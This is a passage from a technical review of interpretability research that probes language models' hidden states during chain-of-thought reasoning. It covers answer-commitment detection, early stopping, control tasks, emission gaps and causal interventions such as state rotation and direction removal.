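| Gemma-4-26B, new sets | 98–99% | 0–7% | 0% | 1–2% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B, new sets | 78–98% | 4–25% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 13–55% |

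The probes transfer well to most of the new problems. Gemma's 62% on MATH-500 is odd, because its probe did much worse on these familiar problems than on new ones. An appendix reports 95% detection and no misses for the best Gemma probe on the same set, so the 62% may come from a different configuration or an error.

#### Why detection is high and exact hits are rare

A signal counts as a detection if it comes at the boundary or soon after it, and as an exact hit only if it comes at the boundary sentence itself. If the boundary is sentence 15, a signal at sentence 15 is both an exact hit and a detection, one at sentence 16 is only a detection, and one at sentence 12 is early. For gpt-oss-20b, the signal therefore came soon after the boundary in about 65% of chains.

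The paper defines a detection as a signal no more than two sentences late, but its detection rate probably includes later signals too. When the researchers compared probe configurations, the shares of early signals, detections and misses nearly always added up to 100%, leaving no share for later signals. The typical delay for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 was 19%. If that is a share of the chain's length, as the text implies, it would be about six sentences in a chain of 30.

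The labels can also change at a different sentence from the boundary. Suppose confidence in the eventual answer starts at 10%, then is 40%, 52% and 90% after three successive sentences. The "final guess" label begins at the second sentence, where confidence passes 50%, but the largest rise comes at the third. A probe that had learned its labels perfectly would therefore mark the boundary one sentence early.

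#### The cost of stopping early

A probe can save many tokens without finding the exact sentence where the boundary falls. Gemma usually reaches the boundary in the first quarter of its chain, so even if the probe detects it late, most of the chain is still unwritten.

Scalena and colleagues can require several "final guess" predictions in a row to avoid stopping on one mistaken prediction. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first one saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full chain's accuracy. Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length was less accurate for the same saving. On the new sets, the probe saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025, 6% on ZebraLogic and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy fell most on ZebraLogic, from 97% to 86%.

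The paper's abstract gives a maximum saving of 55%, which matches the best results for Gemma and Qwen3-14B. Its conclusion gives 35%, which matches the best result for gpt-oss-20b. The detection results cover only chains that improved the answer, but a probe in ordinary use would also run on chains that didn't.

### Reversals in unsure chains and hedging after commitment

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether visible changes of mind reflect changes inside the model. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They called a chain highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 chains met this criterion.

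| Model | Reversals per 100 steps, highly confident chains | Reversals per 100 steps, other chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

In the table, reversals occurred even in chains where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, though they were about twice as common in the other chains. This supports a weaker claim than Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that reversals occur almost exclusively in chains with large shifts in belief. The other chains also need not all contain large shifts, since a chain that stayed at 70% throughout would belong to that group.

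Scalena and colleagues found that hedging is as common after the commitment boundary as before it. In Qwen3-14B, for example, about 12% of sentences on each side began with "but". This may not contradict the finding by Boppana and colleagues, because they compare one chain with another, while Scalena and colleagues compare two parts of the same chain.

Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a model is sure of its answer to one question from the start and writes two reversals per 100 sentences. On a harder question, it is unsure at first, settles on an answer halfway through, and writes five reversals per 100 sentences in both halves. The harder question has more reversals, but their rate within that chain doesn't show whether the model has settled. The studies also count different things. Gemini had instructions to mark only genuine changes of course, whereas Scalena and colleagues counted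 words at the start of a sentence, so their count includes habitual rechecks.

Showing that a reversal changed the model's answer requires step-level evidence that the model's belief shifts near the reversal. Question-level evidence isn't enough, because a hard question may make a model both unsure and more likely to write "wait", even if writing "wait" has no effect. In one chain about a line of Python code, R1 favoured the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when it identified the question as one about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

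Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern across many chains. They defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, then checked the next ten steps for a reversal. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times. GPT-OSS reconsidered in 59% of the ten-step windows after a shift and 35% of the others. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such relation, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a shift.

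In the other direction, R1's belief was hardly more likely to shift after a reversal than at other times. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the definition of a shift. The researchers found no consistent link between individual reversals and changes in belief.

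## What does a successful probe prove?

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains certain information, but not that the model uses it or has settled on an answer. A probe may find an answer in a hidden state only because the model is about to write it, and the model may then reject that answer.

### Readable, used and settled

Suppose a probe finds the number 18 in a hidden state of the baker's chain, just after the model writes that the baker sells 30 rolls. The number is readable if the probe also succeeds on chains it was not trained on. The model uses the number if replacing the state with one that carries 24 changes the model's result from 3 bags to 4. The model has settled on 18 if it would still answer 18 after any further reasoning it is likely to write. Here the 18 could be both readable and used, but the model has not settled on it, because it then divides it by 6.

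How well a probe can read a property is a poor guide to whether the model needs that property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on its predictions. They found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the property's importance to the model.

### Control tasks, shuffled labels and planted signals

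Even the claim that information is readable can be wrong, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes on those tags. ELMo's hidden states can't contain the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

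selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform similarly on the real tags, but the second can learn almost any labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task gives each word a single tag, whereas in the real task a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Memorisation is therefore the best strategy on the control, but it would not be enough on the real task. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

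A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again. Its score should fall to chance. Han, Kim and Jeon ran this check in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Their probe predicted which option R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would mention next, out of the three it did not finally choose. With shuffled labels the probe still scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing, because models tend to discuss the options in order. The researchers therefore did not count that experiment as evidence.

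Planted signals test for the opposite error, in which a probe finds nothing because it is too weak. The experimenter adds a known signal to the hidden states and checks whether the probe detects it. If the probe misses even a strong planted signal, its failure to find a natural one is little evidence that none exists.

### The answer or the next word?

A reasoning chain often names several candidate answers before it reaches a conclusion. Just before the model names a candidate, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe for the final answer could therefore be detecting the upcoming candidate instead, and the two are easy to confuse when that candidate is also the final answer.

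Han and colleagues used artificial logic puzzles to separate the next candidate a model names from its final answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and used only chains in which it had not yet named the right one. At this position they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

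The first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%. The two have different guessing rates. If a puzzle has K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The researchers subtract these rates, averaged over the puzzles, to get the emission gap:

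gap = [accuracy on next candidate − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − average of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 73.2 − 3.5 = 69.7 points

which matches the paper's figure of 69.6 apart from rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 57.5 points.

The final answer became readable mainly just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Guessing would score about 18%.

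| Position | Final answer read correctly |
|---|---|
| Halfway through the chain | 18.1% |
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

Planting a signal in the hidden states helps estimate how strong any earlier trace of the answer could be. When the researchers added the right candidate's vector at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7%. At about a thirtieth of full strength, it was 24.9%. Any natural signal of the same form is therefore probably weaker than a thirtieth of the full planted one, but there could be a signal in a different form that this probe can't detect.

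The final answer may also be partly present. In a larger sample, which included positions after the model had named the right candidate, the probe scored 23.2% against a guessing rate of 18.7%, a difference too large to be chance. The probe beat guessing by almost as much in the main sample, but that sample was too small to rule out chance.

In an exploratory test, the researchers also replaced the hidden state before one candidate with the state before another from the same chain. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The model therefore used this readable information to choose its next words, but replacing it changed the eventual answer in only 0.5% of chains.

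### When the final answer is easier to read

The same paper reports the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, which the researchers tested on multiple-choice exam questions with reasoning mode on. They used an attention probe that could read the whole chain so far, and considered every position where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe for the next option beat always choosing the most common letter by 23.0 points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 62.8.

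Several checks suggest that this probe detected something about the model's own answer. It beat the baseline by 40.2 points even before the chain had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. Copying the last letter mentioned would have gained only 17.5 points. This fits the results of Boppana and colleagues, whose attention probes could predict R1's final answer letter early on easy exam questions.

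The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare, though, because the final letter stays the same throughout a chain and is therefore easier to predict than the next letter, which keeps changing. Even when a probe predicts the final letter well early in a chain, that does not show when the model settled on an answer, because further reasoning might still have changed it.

It is unclear why the order reverses, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments. The researchers tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. But on the logic puzzles, the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably in either model, so half of the comparison is missing.

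In the half that worked, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the final answer more strongly on the exam questions, at one of the two layers tested. The same model showed the next candidate more strongly on the puzzles, which suggests that the reversal doesn't require a different model. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they changed one of their rules after the probes failed an earlier check.

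### How far ahead the answer is readable

On tasks that need several dependent steps, probes seem able to read the precise answer only near the end of the reasoning chain. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from single hidden states. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the same 12 tasks.

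One task was to decide whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing. With one digit left to process, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 51% in both models, about chance. Just after the last digit, that probability rose to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. In another task, about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe could read the answer only after the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

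The late jump in probe accuracy is ambiguous, because a model that has just finished counting is also about to write its answer. The flat stretch before the jump is more informative. The question contains all the digits, so a model could work out the result early, but the probe found no sign of this. This fits the theory that long parity problems are hard for transformers without written steps.

On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, a probe could partly recover the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse impression, because on almost all tasks the early probe was less accurate than the model's direct answers. However, the probe would also be less accurate if it missed some of the available information.

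They also tested whether the early signal could identify questions that don't need a chain. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning and answered directly. It skipped 16.2% of the chains on a set of commonsense questions and none on the digit-counting task. Across all tasks, it skipped 2.8% of chains and average accuracy fell by 0.03 points, a loss of about one correct answer per 100 skipped chains. This is useful evidence because it measures what happens without the chain instead of inferring it from the probe.

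### States that produce the right answer

Another way to make probes more informative is to label hidden states by their effect on the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas copied hidden states from reasoning chains into direct-answer runs. They labeled a state "recovering" if the run then produced the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They did this for 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and commonsense questions.

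Linear probes predicted the label with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe might reach these scores just by detecting a state's position in the chain, because early states succeed more often. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. These scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

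#### Rotating one hidden state

The researchers then used the labels to change the model's answers. Like any vector, a hidden state has a length and a direction. For each question they averaged the recovering states and the failed states from the same chain and combined them:

new direction = average recovering state − 0.5 × average failed state

They rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction, kept the vector's length the same, and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy and the number of tokens the model generated.

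| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Full chain | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Rotated towards the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated towards the average failed state | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Rotated towards the task's average direction | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

One rotation beat the full chain with about a tenth of the tokens. But the model could not have done this by itself, because each direction comes from a chain it had already written for the question, and the experimenter needs the correct answer to decide which states are recovering.

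The direction may therefore contain the answer. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", any state that makes the model say "true" counts as recovering, whether or not it reflects good reasoning. The results for failed states fit this explanation. After rotation towards them, Llama scored 7% on true-or-false logic expressions, where guessing would score 50%, as if it had been steered to the wrong answer. But some of those replies may have contained no answer, which also counted as wrong.

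The task's average direction gave no overall gain, which suggests that the directions don't represent a general ability to solve the task. The researchers also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct-answer prompt, but the predicted directions didn't raise accuracy either. So far, nobody has shown how to find the useful direction without the chain and the correct answer.

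#### Restarting the written reasoning

On arithmetic, the rotated model still wrote out its calculations. Llama used an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on a set of longer expressions. In one example, it wrote out the addition of $21 and $50 before giving $71. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need many of the tokens in a full chain, but it doesn't show that the model can work without the intermediate values.

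An earlier experiment supports this reading. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied single states in the same way on GSM8K. When a copy led Llama to write full reasoning, the answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when Llama wrote only an answer. Many of the successful copies seem to have restarted the written reasoning that the prompt had forbidden.

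Copies from early in Llama's chains also succeeded more often than later ones, at 33.6% for the first quarter and 22.0% for the last. If the states worked by carrying finished results, later ones should do better, because the chain has calculated more by then. Later states did do better when the model was limited to fewer than 25 tokens after the copy, which left little room for new reasoning.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also found at least one successful copy for 99.5% of the questions, including most of those that the full chain got wrong. They tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, typically over 2,000 attempts per question, which makes the high figure less surprising. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the copies still gave the correct answer. Most successes therefore depended on the content of the state, but disturbing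 the model was sometimes enough to produce the correct answer.

### Removing a direction

Copying a state into another run can show that its information is enough to change an answer, as the swaps of filler states did. To find out whether the model needs the information, an experimenter can remove it. If d is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

new h = h − α × (h · d) × d

where h · d measures how far h points along d, and α is the strength of the removal. Suppose h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0). With α = 1 the result is (0, 4), so the part along d is gone. With α = 10 the result is (−27, 4), which points strongly the other way.

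In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method on the direction that makes a model write the token for the correct answer. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles with invented words, where removing the direction at layer 55 of 64 switched 55% of the answers between right and wrong. On graduate-level science questions, at most 10% of answers switched in any of the four models tested.

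These results show that changing the direction can affect the answer, but they are weak evidence that the model had already chosen its answer. The 55% is 11 of 20 questions, and choosing the strongest effect exaggerates it. Any strength above 1 reverses the signal instead of removing it. In some runs the model produced only repeated fragments of the invented words, so its answer may have changed because the intervention damaged its ability to write. Removing a word's direction from a late layer might also stop the model from writing that word even if it had not yet decided on an answer.

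Two checks would make such a result more convincing, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes both as part of the standard method. Removing the information should hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and putting it back should restore performance.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the first check to a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating hidden vectors instead of writing text. Linear probes could read properties of the puzzle from these vectors, but removing the probes' directions had about the same small effect as removing random ones. Changing the whole state had a much larger effect, so the network did use its hidden states, but the probes had not identified the part it relied on.

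*ChainSearch* found a similar gap by adding directions instead of removing them. It trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic game in which the model searches for a way to reach a target number and backs up from dead ends. By the end of a chain, probes could predict whether the solution would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. Yet none of the directions it tested consistently improved the model's reasoning, even those optimised to make a correct answer more likely.

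A model may still use information when an intervention on it fails. The model may store the information across many directions, or the intervention may produce a hidden state unlike any that normally occurs. Before using their probe's direction to steer answers, Han and colleagues checked whether the method could change an answer just before the model wrote it. The method failed in all 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment.

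Li and colleagues also tested the chain itself, which shows more directly whether the model has settled on an answer. They looked for steps where the logit lens showed almost no change in the probability of the correct answer, and where the lens and the text gave different indications of whether the model had reached it. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The logit lens can therefore help identify steps that matter little, but the evidence that they matter little comes from changing the text.

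### Controls for finding the step that helped

Suppose a probe's estimated probability that the answer is 3 rises sharply when the model writes "Therefore divide the 18 rolls by 6". An experimenter has to rule out other explanations for the rise before concluding that this step helped.

| Other explanation for the result | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe recognises the question or the position | Test on new questions, and train another probe with labels shuffled within each position |
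| The model is about to write "3" | Train a second probe, at the same positions, to predict the next number the model writes |
| The probe is too weak to find the answer earlier | Check that it trained properly, then plant a weak signal at earlier positions |
| The model knew the answer before the chain | Force a direct answer and apply the probe before the first token |
| The model doesn't use the information | Replace the state with one from a problem with a different answer, and compare this with a random change of the same size |
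| The experimenter picked the best result | Choose the layer, position and strength on one set of questions and report results on another |
| The model would have succeeded without the step | Resample from just before the step and exclude continuations that contain the same idea |

The first three controls concern what the probe reads, and passing them would show only that the answer became readable at this step. To find out whether the step helped, the experimenter has to compare the model's answers with and without it. That comparison should include chains that end in wrong answers, because a step that makes the model settle on a wrong answer, such as 18, could produce as sharp a jump in a probe of its final answer as a step that leads to the right one.
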